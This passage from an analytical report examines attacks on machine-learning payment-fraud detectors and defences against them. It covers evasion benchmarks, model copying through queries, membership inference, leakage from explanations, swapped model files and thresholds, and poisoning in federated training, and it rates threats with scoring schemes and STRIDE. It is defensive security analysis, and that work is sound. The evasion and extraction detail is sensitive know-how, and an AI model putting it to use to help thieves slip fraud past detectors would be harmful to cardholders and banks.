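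The results for payments are more reassuring, because most of the apparent vulnerability came from changes that a thief could not make. On the IEEE-CIS data, the attack cut the score by 83% when it could change anything, but by only 5% under the strictest protocol. It changed an average of only 4.3 decisions per test set of roughly 11,800 payments, about 410 of them fraudulent. On the simulated card payments, the reduction shrank from 99% to 20%.

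Even the strictest protocol limits the attack in ways that real thieves are not limited. The attack could move each numerical feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If amounts had a standard deviation of $200, the thief could change the amount by no more than $20, whereas a real thief could spend half as much. The same limit applied to categories, which the data represent with ones and zeros. The attack could lower a one only to 0.9 and raise a zero only to 0.1, so the repair step, which keeps the larger value, always restored the original category. The test therefore did not cover a thief who went to a different type of shop.

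The protocol also affects which model ranks highest. Under Square Attack on the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when any change counted, but the order reversed once the researchers discarded invalid records. The second ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, because the network's score after discarding, 0.432, was almost exactly its score without an attack. To choose a model, a bank would need results for all the candidates under the strictest protocol, but FraudBench applies it mainly to the neural network.

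### Which obstacles the experiments include

Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 paper on real-world fraud detection lists the obstacles that make evasion harder in practice than in most experiments. Attackers have to pay for cards, which investigators may later block. Attackers also face features that they cannot see or can barely influence, and the model changes while they study it. The table shows how far the experiments include these obstacles.

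| Obstacle | Carminati and colleagues (2020) | Cartella and colleagues (loans) | Fok and colleagues | FRAUD-RLA | FraudBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possible payment must produce the features | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| The attacker cannot see some features | Only partial history, in the black-box case | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attempts are limited | Yes, without probing | No | No | Yes, up to 4,000 | No |
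| Fraud is rare | About 1% | No, 30% | Yes, 0.17% | No, 50% | Yes, for payments |
| Investigators may block the card later | No | No | No | No | No |
| The model changes during the attack | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the experiments includes delayed investigation or retraining during the attack. Lunghi and colleagues' own FRAUD-RLA comes closest to a card thief's situation, but it assumes that the attacker learns the true outcome immediately. It also does not handle categories, such as merchant type, or limits on how often a thief can pay without raising an alarm. The researchers describe it as a research tool, not an immediate threat to real systems.

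How much the missing obstacles matter depends on how many cards the attacker has. Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker with an unlimited supply could use each card only once while studying the system. Blocking a card later would then not hinder the attack, and the attacker could finish before the model changed. An attacker with 20 cards could barely begin to study the system.

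All these experiments tested models that treat each payment as a row in a table. Their results do not apply directly to graph-based detectors, which also use the links between cards, merchants, devices and accounts. A thief can lower the amount of each purchase to make it look ordinary, but several stolen cards used on the same phone remain linked.

### Defences and how attackers can respond

Adversarial training, the idea behind Paladini and colleagues' invented frauds, was the best defence for the neural network in FraudBench. Under the strictest protocol, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.412 to 0.453 on the IEEE-CIS payments, from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated card payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans. It did not help on the 2013 card data, where only the unrestricted test was possible.

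An attacker can respond to adversarial training by disguising fraud in a different way. The FraudBench model was trained and tested against the same attack, which favours the defence. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one kind of change typically gives no guarantee against others.

FraudBench also tested a simpler defence, which pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. This lowered the score on both sets of payments. The defence is poorly suited to the threat because a careful thief avoids extreme values.

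Limits on repeated attempts make probing slower and more expensive. A limit per card would hardly affect FRAUD-RLA, which can use a new card each time, so the firm also has to count attempts per device, internet connection and merchant. The thief can respond by varying these or by waiting. But at ten attempts a day, 300 attempts take a month. The example processor releases four new models in that time, so what the thief learned early on may no longer hold.

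The firm can also reveal less when it declines a payment. If some messages say "insufficient funds" and others "suspected fraud", a thief can tell which declines came from the fraud check. A single general message hides this, but honest customers then don't know whether to call the bank or use another card. HopSkipJump and FRAUD-RLA would still work, because the thief can always see whether the purchase went through.

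A more lasting defence is to rely on features the customer cannot control. Locking such features reduced the valid changed decisions on the IEEE-CIS data from 93.7 to 4.3, and Lunghi and colleagues say they are now studying how to train classifiers to favour them. The neural network that approved 97% of FRAUD-RLA's attempts included such features, so including them is not enough. The firm has to check that a suspicious history can still raise the score above the threshold when the amount and time look ideal. A thief could respond by choosing cards with a suitable history or making small purchases first, and new cards have little history to rely on.

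Combining several models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Carminati and colleagues' combination of a random forest and an unsupervised model detected the attack on every victim of the €2,500 transfers, but on only 36% of victims when the attacker made fewer, larger transfers. In FraudBench, a combination of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network scored 0.030 on the IEEE-CIS payments under the strictest protocol, slightly worse than ranking the payments at random. That figure is hard to interpret because the main attack needs a gradient and XGBoost does not provide one. Still, models that learn from the same payments are likely to share weaknesses. A bank could test for this by measuring how many of the disguised frauds that evade one model also evade the others.

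## Theft and alteration of the model itself

Unlike evasion, which leaves a fraud model unchanged, the attacks in this section either take something from the model, such as a working copy or facts about the people in its training data, or change how it makes decisions. Three of them can extract information through ordinary use of the system, and they differ in what the attacker must be able to observe.

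| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the attacker needs | Is an approve-or-decline answer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A copy that decides much like the original | Answers to many payments | Yes, but fraud scores make it much quicker |
| Membership inference | Knowledge that a certain record was in the training data | The record itself, and the model's response to it | In principle, with up to thousands of attempts per record |
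| Model inversion | All or part of a record the attacker doesn't have | Fraud scores or, better, explanations | Rarely, because each answer reveals so little |

### Copying a model from its answers

An intruder who downloads the model file obtains the original model. In extraction, the attacker collects the model's answers and trains an imitation on them, without accessing the file. The attacker can then use the imitation as a surrogate model for evasion. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also distinguishes theft of the file from extraction.

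An attacker who sees exact fraud scores can work out a simple model from a few payments. In the invented rule from the feature-store example, a payment scores 0.02, plus 0.05 for each earlier payment on the card in the last hour, plus 0.15 at a new merchant. A first payment at a familiar merchant scores 0.02, a second within the hour scores 0.07, and a first payment at a new merchant scores 0.17, so these three scores are enough to work out every number in the rule.

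An attacker who sees only approvals and declines has to find the limits by trial and error. With the threshold at 0.60, the firm declines a payment at a familiar merchant after 12 earlier payments, and at a new merchant after nine. The attacker can work out from this that a new merchant counts for about as much as three earlier payments. This doesn't reveal the weights, but a thief who only wants to stay below the threshold doesn't need them.

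*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a query-based attack that copied five types of model, including random forests, on six public datasets. The attacker knew the type of model, had some similar data and saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer. The attacker could make 100 queries for the smallest dataset and 1,000 for the others. The attack first generates varied records. It then takes pairs that the model classified differently and repeatedly tests points between them, so that more queries fall near the boundary between classes. The remaining queries change one feature at a time.

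The copy of a random forest agreed with the original on 91.3% of new records in a crop dataset, but on only 73.4% in a dataset of handwritten digits. None of the six datasets contains payments, and overall agreement would be a poor measure for fraud. The example processor's model flags 6,490 of a million payments at the higher threshold, so a copy that approved every payment would agree with it 99.35% of the time. A useful test would measure agreement on the flagged payments and on those just below the threshold.

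A shopper would also find it hard to make 1,000 queries, since each is a payment and the shopper cannot control most aggregated features. A merchant that receives fraud scores from its processor is in a better position. The online shop in the earlier example takes 9,000 payments in 90 days, so it would get 9,000 scored examples without making suspicious queries, though it would still lack the model's other inputs, such as each card's spending history. Outsiders with no payment records would need to copy the model without data, and *TabKD* (2026) points out that methods for doing this, developed mainly for images, may work poorly on tables, partly because ensembles of trees provide no gradient to follow.

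The processor can make copying harder by giving merchants a broad risk band instead of an exact score, though merchants that set their own thresholds would lose precision. It can also limit queries and look for unusual patterns in them. These measures would not catch a merchant that saves the scores it receives, and they do not address side channels, which are unintended traces of the computation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes side channels as an alternative for attackers who have little access to queries or data.

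### Finding out whose records the model learned from

Membership inference works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones. In many models, training records lie farther from the boundary between the possible answers, so it takes a larger change to the record to flip the answer. The attacker, who already has a person's record, measures that distance to infer whether the model was trained on it.

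An attacker can measure a record's distance from the decision boundary with far fewer queries if the model explains its answers. A counterfactual explanation gives a slightly altered record that would have received a different answer, so the size of the alteration indicates the distance. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) used this method to attack neural networks that returned only an answer and an explanation. The attacker needed about 30 records whose membership in the training data was already known, and then one query for each new record. The attack was right up to 95% of the time on shopping records with 600 features, but did no better than chance on census records with 14 features.

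Hamdache and colleagues attribute the census result to the small number of features and to the model performing as well on new records as on those it was trained on. A fraud model trained on 90 million payments may also generalise well. The 180,000 frauds among them could still be more exposed if the firm gives them extra weight in training, though neither dataset settles the question.

An attacker who sees neither explanations nor scores has to find the model's decision boundary by trial and error. Hamdache and colleagues report that one such attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the best score-based attack. With fewer than 100 queries, it was only about four percentage points better than assuming that every correctly classified record was in the training data. At a checkout, each query would be a payment that changes the card's history, so the attacker could not keep testing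 the same record.

The financial data closest to card payments are applications for home-equity credit. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report that an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues on these data correctly identified 5.13% of the training records and mistook 1% of the other records for training records. Among 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, that is about 51 correct identifications and ten mistakes. An attacker could use this method to identify a few people with some confidence, although it misses almost everyone in the training data. In several other settings, its performance was close to guessing.

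An attacker who learns that a payment was in the training data usually learns very little about the cardholder. The example processor trains on every payment from the last 90 days, so anyone who knows that it handled a payment in that period already knows that the payment was in the training data. Membership in the training data is more sensitive when a bank selects the records, for instance when it trains a model only on customers it has investigated.

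Tabular foundation models, which read example records along with each new case, have the same weakness. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that these example records leaked in all four settings tested, including one in which the attacker saw only the model's final answers. The attacks were more successful when the attacker had more access.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record affects the result much. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off among resistance to privacy attacks, accuracy and the quality of explanations. Fraud models could lose a lot of accuracy, since a new scheme may appear in only a few hundred payments and the noise could hide it.

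### What explanations and reason codes reveal

Model inversion reconstructs all or part of a record that the attacker has never seen. Some of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review recover the record being scored rather than one from the training data, so they work even if the model has memorised nothing.

Many firms explain scores with Shapley values, which divide a score among the features that produced it. In a simple additive rule, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose cards average one earlier payment in the last hour, and a leaked report for one payment attributes 0.65 of the score to that feature. A reader who knows that the feature's weight is 0.05 can calculate that the card made 0.65 / 0.05 + 1 = 14 earlier payments in that hour, even though the report doesn't state the number.

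More complicated models need a more elaborate attack. A review by Oksuz and colleagues describes how Luo and colleagues tested one on machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted their own records to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then reconstructed another person's inputs from the Shapley values in that person's report. Because the attacker needs no query about the victim, the bank has to guard the reports as carefully as the payment records rather than rely mainly on query limits. Removing a sensitive field from a report may not be enough, since another study in the review inferred hidden attributes from correlated features.

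A reason code, such as "too many recent payments", is a much shorter explanation, and Magara and colleagues' results suggest that it gives little help in copying a model. Using a ranking of feature importance to choose which features to vary was on average 0.16 percentage points worse than choosing at random. The numerical cut-offs in one kind of explanation helped by up to 41 points, but they were quartiles of the background data, and the attacker could usually calculate equally good cut-offs from their own data. CUTPURSE used no explanations, and on datasets with numerical features it beat the earlier explanation-based attack by 7 points.

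A reason code may still help a thief who does not want to copy the model, because it indicates what to change on the next attempt. A counterfactual is more useful. For the declined $300 purchase in the evasion example, it would show that the firm would have approved $255, so the thief would not need to probe. Oksuz and colleagues also cite work that exactly reconstructed decision trees from counterfactuals. That method needs the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies, which Magara and colleagues note that real services rarely offer.

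It makes sense to give investigators the full explanation, log who opens it, and tell customers only what they need to resolve the problem. Turning off explanations would not remove the risk, because an attacker can build a surrogate model and generate explanations from that instead.

### Swapped files, forged entries and altered libraries

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that build and run machine-learning models, describes a typical safeguard in which a model must pass automated performance tests and a manual review before release. An intruder can avoid both checks by replacing the model file afterwards.

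The server can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one in the model registry. But if the intruder can also write to the registry, they can enter the checksum of the false file, along with invented test results and an approval. A digital signature gives stronger protection if the firm keeps the signing key outside the registry.

A valid signature does not prove that the right model is running. An intruder can leave every file alone and change the registry entry so that last year's model goes live. That model's signature, test results and approval are all genuine, but it misses types of fraud that have appeared since. The firm therefore needs to sign the release order too, including the version and date, and have each server report which model version it is running to a monitor that the registry's administrators don't control.

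A processor can also introduce a poisoned model itself by downloading one from a public registry. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, attackers publish such models there. Training the next model from scratch removes the downloaded weights, but a backdoor could survive if the processor only fine-tunes them.

A compromised software library can change the decision while the model file stays intact. For example, an altered scoring library could return 0.10 for every payment at one shop, and the model's checksum and signature would still match. The firm can detect this by scoring the logged inputs again on a separate machine that doesn't use the same copy of the library, since that copy would repeat the error. As in the feature-store example, this doesn't help when the inputs themselves are false.

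*Towards Secure MLOps* gives ShadowRay as an example of weak security in machine-learning software, where missing authentication let attackers seize computing resources. An intruder with control of a training or scoring server could attempt any of the changes above, although ShadowRay was not an attack on a fraud model. Firms can reduce the risk by specifying the exact version of each library, checking its signature and testing updates before they reach the live system.

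### A changed threshold and unchanged accuracy

An intruder can let fraud through without altering the model, by changing the threshold in the decision layer or adding one rule there.

The table shows an invented day at the example processor, assuming that it declines every payment above the threshold. In the second column, an intruder has raised the threshold for everyone. In the third, the intruder has added a rule that approves every payment at an accomplice's shop, where thieves make 100 of the day's 2,000 fraudulent payments.

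| | Approved threshold | Threshold raised | Exception for one shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds declined | 1,500 | 600 | 1,425 |
| Frauds approved | 500 | 1,400 | 575 |
| Honest payments declined | 4,990 | 300 | 4,990 |
| All payments declined | 6,490 | 900 | 6,415 |
| Recall | 75% | 30% | 71% |
| Accuracy of decisions | 99.45% | 99.83% | 99.44% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

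The model gives every payment the same fraud score in all three cases. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how those scores rank the payments, so it doesn't change. A weekly test that reads the approved threshold from the release record will also continue to show 75% recall. The accuracy of the live decisions rises when the intruder raises the threshold, because the firm stops declining thousands of honest customers.

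Almeida's alarm goes off when declines fall by 20%, so it would catch the second case within hours but miss the third, where declines fall by about 1%. Live recall would show the damage in both cases, but only after customers report the frauds.

A quicker check needs no labels. The firm logs each payment's score and decision, and an independent program compares them with a copy of the approved threshold and rules. In the second case, the program would find 5,590 payments that the firm should have declined, and in the third it would find 75. The check depends on an accurate log, so the service that makes decisions should not be able to edit past entries. A second person also needs to approve changes to thresholds and rules. Fraud teams may have to change rules within minutes during an attack, so a firm could allow emergency changes that expire unless somebody confirms them.

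### When banks train a model together

In each round of federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to every member bank. Each bank trains the model on its own payments and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. The coordinator then averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

In this example, five banks jointly train the invented scoring rule, in which a new merchant currently adds 0.15 to the score. The table shows what happens to that weight in one round of training, first when all five banks are honest and then when bank E is dishonest.

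| Member | Update, all honest | Update, bank E dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Bank B | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Bank C | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Bank D | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Bank E | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| Average | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| New weight | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A payment at a new merchant after nine others in the previous hour scores 0.02 + 9 × 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.64 with the unmanipulated weight, and the banks decline it. With the manipulated weight it scores 0.57, and all five banks approve it. If the coordinator gives larger members more influence, bank E could strengthen the attack by overstating how many payments it trained on.

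Robust averaging limits one member's influence. The median of the five updates in the dishonest round is +0.02, so the new weight would be 0.17, as before. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about +0.017 and a weight of 0.167.

A malicious member can still shift the model gradually. If bank E sends −0.02 every round, the trimmed mean drops that value but also drops bank B's +0.03, so each round's result is about 0.003 lower than it would be with an honest bank E. Over 20 rounds the difference reaches about 0.07, as much as the one crude update achieved under plain averaging, unless the honest members' later updates correct it. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks like this, which push in the same direction every round. Other attacks imitate the pattern of positive and negative changes in honest updates, or alter only a few influential weights.

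Robust averaging also has a drawback for honest members. Banks have different customers, so one bank may see a new scheme before the others. If that bank proposes +0.20 because thieves have started to use unfamiliar merchants, the median excludes its value, as it excluded bank E's, and the other members learn about the scheme later.

Zeng and colleagues list credit-risk and fraud models among the systems such attacks could degrade, but warn that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks and that banks' private data make results hard to reproduce. The five-bank example shows how an update moves a weight, but not how much fraud would pass in a consortium whose model has thousands of weights, or whether robust averaging would preserve what the members know about rare frauds.

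Training records can leak even when each bank keeps its own. Oksuz and colleagues mention earlier attacks that reconstruct training data from the gradients exchanged during distributed training. Hamdache and colleagues note that a member of a shared training scheme knows some of the training records, which their membership attack needs for calibration. A consortium can encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, but the coordinator then can't take a simple median or see which member sent an outlier.

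The members can test each new model before using it. If every bank runs the model on its own confirmed frauds and reports how many scored below the threshold, the results from the other four banks should reveal bank E's manipulation. This test would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### One model for several payment tasks

Payment firms are also starting to replace separate models with large shared ones. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that researchers at JPMorganChase described such a model in a paper published on 11 November 2026. It detects fraud and predicts whether a payment will be authorised and whether a retry will succeed. The bank trained it on up to 400 billion tokens, or small units of data, from card payments, wire transfers and transfers through the US bank network ACH.

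The shared model was up to 85.5% better at detecting card fraud than the bank's single-task models. The gain was 27.4% for ACH transfer fraud and 22.8% for predicting retries. The practical value of these relative gains depends on the starting point, since raising recall from 40% to 74% and raising it from 4% to 7.4% are both gains of about 85%.

Other firms are doing similar work. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. It also describes Visa's TREASURE, trained on six billion card transactions to predict a cardholder's next transaction. When adapted to a new business, Ant International's model for card-payment risk did 34.5% better on a business metric than the same design trained from scratch (*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, 2026). Mastercard maintains thousands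 of models for different markets, uses and customers, and hopes that one large model will replace many of them.

With this design, one compromise could affect several tasks, though this is an inference, not a reported incident. If an intruder altered the shared part of a model like JPMorgan's so that certain stolen-card payments looked ordinary, the fraud scores of those payments might fall and their predicted chance of authorisation might rise. The bank might then retry some of the payments that had failed. With three separate models, the intruder would have to alter each one.

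The spread of the damage would depend on where the attacker made the change. These systems often add a small task-specific part to the shared one, and altering only the fraud part would leave the other tasks unaffected. A change to the shared part could also last longer than at the example processor, because a firm is unlikely to retrain on hundreds of billions of tokens every week. But the firm has fewer files to protect, and a careless change might disrupt authorisation or retry predictions. The firm learns the outcomes of authorisations and retries much sooner than it receives fraud labels, so it could notice the problem before the first chargebacks arrive.

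## Rating the threats by likelihood and damage

A processor cannot protect every payment, label, feature and model file equally well, so it must decide which attacks to address first. The usual approach is to estimate each attack's likelihood of success and the damage it would do, then multiply the two. For fraud models, both estimates are unreliable because most published success rates come from simulations that assume the attacker already has the necessary access.

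### A scoring method from 2021

In 2021, Bitton and colleagues devised a method for scoring threats to machine-learning systems in general. They list 15 assets, including the feature store, the labelling process and the model, and describe attackers by what they know and by 11 kinds of access. They modelled the method on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

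Eight security experts compared the attributes of attacks in pairs. For example, they judged whether data resembling the training set or control over a sensor is harder to obtain, and by how much. Experts whose answers contradicted each other had to revise them. The experts' final answers agreed fairly well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the averages of those answers became the weights in a severity score.

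| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Evasion using the model's scores | 7.6 |
| Theft of the model file | 7.0 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 6.9 |
| Poisoning, eight variants | 5.6–6.8 |

The experts gave most weight to what the attacker needs, and less to the attack's impact and success rate. Poisoning scores low because it requires write access to the training set, but at a card processor anyone with a card can add payments to that set. The high scores for attacks through queries are also questionable here, because a shopper's query is a payment and may use up a stolen card.

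The weights for impact may not suit a fraud team either. The experts rated information disclosure as the most serious outcome (0.081), followed by tampering (0.066) and denial of service (0.024). A processor that loses money whenever a disguised fraud gets through might well put tampering first.

### Routes through a network

To rate a particular system, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that works out the routes an attacker could take through a network. The method multiplies the likelihoods of the necessary steps in a route. If two independent routes with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same place, the attacker's chance of getting there is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. Risk is the likelihood of reaching the goal multiplied by the impact.

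The demonstration uses an invented company whose web server and scoring service are open to the internet. Both can connect to the feature store, which supplies the data for hourly retraining. An attacker can either query the scoring service until an input evades detection, or break into the web server and then the feature store to poison the training data.

| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
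| Evasion through the scoring service | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning through the feature store | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

On these figures the company should deal with evasion first, even though poisoning has twice the impact. This ranking depends on the value used for an attack with low performance, which is 0.71 in the paper's formula but 0.35 in its worked example. With 0.71, the poisoning route has a risk of 0.20, the same as evasion. The example's value makes more sense, since an attack that performs poorly should be less likely to succeed. The formula may repeat the values for ordinary software flaws, where "low" refers to complexity and makes an attack easier.

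The impact values are also rough. The example counts tampering as one third and adds another third for denial of service, although the experts considered denial of service much less serious. Under the experts' weights, poisoning would have about 1.4 times the impact of evasion.

This method treats the feature store as a place where an attacker can steal data or poison the next model. None of the listed techniques changes a stored value just before the model reads it. If the scoring service reads live values from the same store, an intruder needs only the two break-ins, and the risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.14. This assumes the intruder knows which value to change.

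An insider who can already write to the feature store doesn't need to break in, so the likelihoods of both break-ins become 1. The risk of poisoning rises to 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23 and the risk of an altered live value rises to 0.33. Evasion stays at 0.20, so it drops from first place to last even though the model hasn't changed.

Later schemes take more account of the system under attack. *FRAME* (2025) describes a questionnaire about the system, in which each answer affects how feasible an attack appears. The risk score then combines feasibility, impact and the attack's measured success rate. *CORTEX* (2025), another scoring scheme, criticises CVSS for not adjusting for AI-specific risks and for ignoring the stages of an AI system's life. A processor that used *FRAME* would still need a success rate for each attack, and research on card payments provides few that apply to a working system.

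### STRIDE and a fraud model

A ranking can only include threats that somebody has thought of. Microsoft's STRIDE is the most widely used scheme for finding threats, according to Portland State University's *Threat Modeling*. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example in a fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A thief answers the bank's call as the cardholder |
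| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder lowers a card's hourly payment count |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An investigator denies having cleared a fraud, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder reads customers' spending averages |
| Denial of service | Availability | Somebody floods the feature store, so fraud scores arrive late |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user with read access gains the power to change features |

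The team diagrams the system's outside users, processes, data stores and data flows, and considers all six threats for each part. The example processor has seven items, from the payment records to the threshold, so the team has 42 questions to answer. It can dismiss some quickly, since a stored file, for example, cannot impersonate anyone.

The team then has to rate the threats it has found. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which uses a pedestrian-detection system as its example, a security engineer estimates each threat's likelihood from known attacks. An architect assesses the effect on the system, and another engineer estimates the consequences for operations. The ratings draw on each person's expertise, but they are still judgements.

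STRIDE is better at finding break-ins than attacks through ordinary use. It covers a thief who uses somebody else's card, because the thief is spoofing the cardholder. But a fraudster can also pay with their own card at an accomplice's shop so that the model will learn to trust the pattern. This doesn't involve impersonating anyone or altering any records, so a team could easily answer all 42 questions and miss the attack.

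Researchers have tried to adapt the scheme. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE AI*, define the security properties that each machine-learning asset needs, then identify threats to those properties and choose controls. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* uses a healthcare system to show how to put such assets in the diagram. It criticises earlier studies, including one by Mauri and Damiani, for not showing how to analyse conventional and adversarial attacks together.

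Mwarangu and colleagues applied STRIDE to a fraud model, using the IEEE-CIS online payment data. They found that the model was susceptible to identity spoofing and sensitive to targeted changes in its features, and that the system developed bottlenecks under a simulated denial-of-service attack. They also used Isolation Forest to flag unusual payments, which caught manipulated payments and reduced false positives but significantly lowered recall.

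The findings cover spoofing, tampering and denial of service, but they do not show which threat a processor should address first, because the paper's abstract gives no figures for these effects. A public dataset is poorly suited to testing repudiation or elevation of privilege, because those threats depend on a firm's logs and permissions.

### Four threats at the example processor

The ratings below are illustrative and use invented probabilities, numbers of frauds and durations, some based on earlier examples. Each rating covers one campaign by one determined attacker and assumes that every fraud that passes costs the example processor $200. The expected loss is the chance that the attacker gets the necessary access, multiplied by the chance that the attack then works and by the loss if it does.

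Evasion requires only a supply of stolen cards, so the chance of access is 1. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a disguise that works, and then gets 100 extra frauds a day past the model. Cardholders' reports and the next weekly models stop this after 20 days. At $200 per fraud, the loss is 100 × 20 × $200 = $400,000.

Poisoning through payments also needs only cards. Its assumed chance of success is 10%, because the Milan experiments did not separate the effect of poisoning from that of evasion. If it works, the effect lasts 30 days, since payments the attacker made with their own card keep their correct "legitimate" labels and continue to skew new models. At 100 frauds a day, the loss is $600,000.

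To flip labels, an outsider has to bribe an investigator or take over an account, which has a 5% chance of happening here. The false labels then have a 50% chance of pushing the type of payment the attacker wants to make below the threshold. The attacker can keep reversing cardholders' reports as they arrive, so the error lasts 60 days and costs $1.2 million.

The online feature store is the hardest target for an outsider, who has a 2% chance of gaining access, but changing a value there works 90% of the time. The intruder resets the hourly counts of 50 cards a day and makes eight payments on each card before its count recovers, for a total of 400 frauds a day. The firm discovers the tampering after ten days, when it recalculates the features of reported frauds, and has lost $800,000 by then.

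| Threat | Chance of access for an outsider | Chance that it then works | Loss if it works | Expected loss: outsider | Expected loss: insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 100% | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Poisoning through payments | 100% | 10% | $600,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Flipped labels | 5% | 50% | $1,200,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Altered online feature | 2% | 90% | $800,000 | $14,400 | $720,000 |

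The last column assumes that the attacker already has write access to the labels or the online store. The altered feature then moves from last place to first, and evasion falls to third. An insider could also read the feature store to plan how to disguise fraud better, which would make evasion more dangerous than its rating in the table.

Parts of this ranking are sensitive to the estimates. If flipped labels worked 60% of the time instead of 50%, they would tie with the altered feature. If an outsider's chance of reaching the labels were 10%, flipped labels would tie with poisoning for second place. The gap between insider attacks and evasion is larger, but it depends on slow detection. If the processor recalculated all its features every night, it would discover the altered counts after one day and about $80,000 in losses. The expected loss from an insider would then drop to $72,000, well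 below that from evasion.

The table also compares single campaigns, although a bank has to budget for a whole year. If the processor faces four evasion campaigns for every insider who alters features, evasion costs more in total ($800,000 against $720,000). No reliable figures exist for how often either happens, so a processor could make a first estimate from its own fraud and disciplinary records.

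### Confirmed attacks, tests and invented cases

A record of real attacks would be the best source for those frequencies, but only some of the available evidence concerns crimes.

| Evidence | What happened | Bearing on fraud models |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attack | In ShadowRay, intruders took over computing resources | The target was machine-learning infrastructure, not a fraud model |
| Confirmed abuse | Cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves | Can create false labels, usually without any intention of affecting the model |
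| Published flaws | Feast and Label Studio had serious vulnerabilities | Show possible ways in, but not that anyone used them against a bank |
| Researchers' test | Cartella and colleagues got six of 44 altered frauds accepted by a production system | Shows that evasion can work outside the laboratory; the type of transaction is undisclosed |
| Practitioners' accounts | Almeida expects attackers to find weaknesses, and Lunghi and colleagues describe fraudsters testing batches of cards | Plausible, but they give no count or named case |
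| Invented cases | Bitton and colleagues attack a made-up network | Useful for practising the method, but no evidence of frequency |

ISACA's *Threat Modeling Revisited* belongs in the last group. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, illustrates the method with a bank that maps its fraud-detection system. Such examples can look like case studies when quoted out of context.

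The evidence in the table includes no confirmed case of criminals poisoning, copying or altering a payment-fraud model. Evasion in the broad sense happens whenever a fraudster chooses a payment that looks ordinary, but the firm usually cannot tell whether the fraudster calculated the amount or guessed it.

A lack of public cases is weak evidence that calculated evasion is rare. If each successful attack had a 2% chance of being recognised and published, there would be a 55% chance that none of 30 such attacks became public. Firms may also lack the means to recognise an attack. Bitton and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 organisations, which found that practitioners were not equipped to detect or respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems, though security tools may have improved since then.

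The same lack of cases would be stronger evidence about attacks that leave clear traces, such as a replaced model file. If firms detected and published half of those attacks, there would be only about a 3% chance that five attacks would all stay out of the public record. But banks have reasons to keep such incidents quiet, so the true share could be much lower than half.

Criminals may also have little need for these methods. At the higher threshold, the example processor misses 500 of its 2,000 daily frauds without anyone attacking the model. A thief who already gets one payment in four through might buy more stolen cards rather than train a surrogate model. This could change if the processor improved its recall or stolen cards became scarce.

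### What the payment industry's guidance covers

PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard for firms that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, has also published *AI Principles* for AI systems used in payments. The principles require these systems to meet any PCI standard that applies to them, and the rest is guidance. The table compares the principles, and the PCI DSS requirements they cite, with the threats to a fraud model.

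| Threat | Relevant guidance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through payments | Protect against data poisoning; keep validating the system after release | How to detect harmful payments that arrive by the normal route |
| Compromise of labels | Least privilege (Requirement 7); logs (Requirement 10) | False disputes, and who may change a label from fraud to legitimate |
| Tampering with stored data, features or the model | Least privilege and logs; change control (Requirement 6); checks on where models and training data come from | Whether the features the model receives match the payment records |
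| Evasion | Protect against attacks aimed at making fraudulent payments; keep validating the system (Requirements 6 and 11) | How to test against disguised payments, and what recall is acceptable |
| Copying the model or extracting data | Keep secrets and unprotected card data out of training sets; filter outputs | How much to reveal through fraud scores and explanations |

The PCI Security Standards Council offers these requirements as examples, so a gap in the table is a gap in the principles but not necessarily in PCI DSS as a whole. The requirements cover intruders best and people who use the system as intended least. The Council describes data poisoning as the exploitation of an unsecured interface, but a fraudster who poisons a model with purchases uses the same interface as every other customer, so the firm can't close it.

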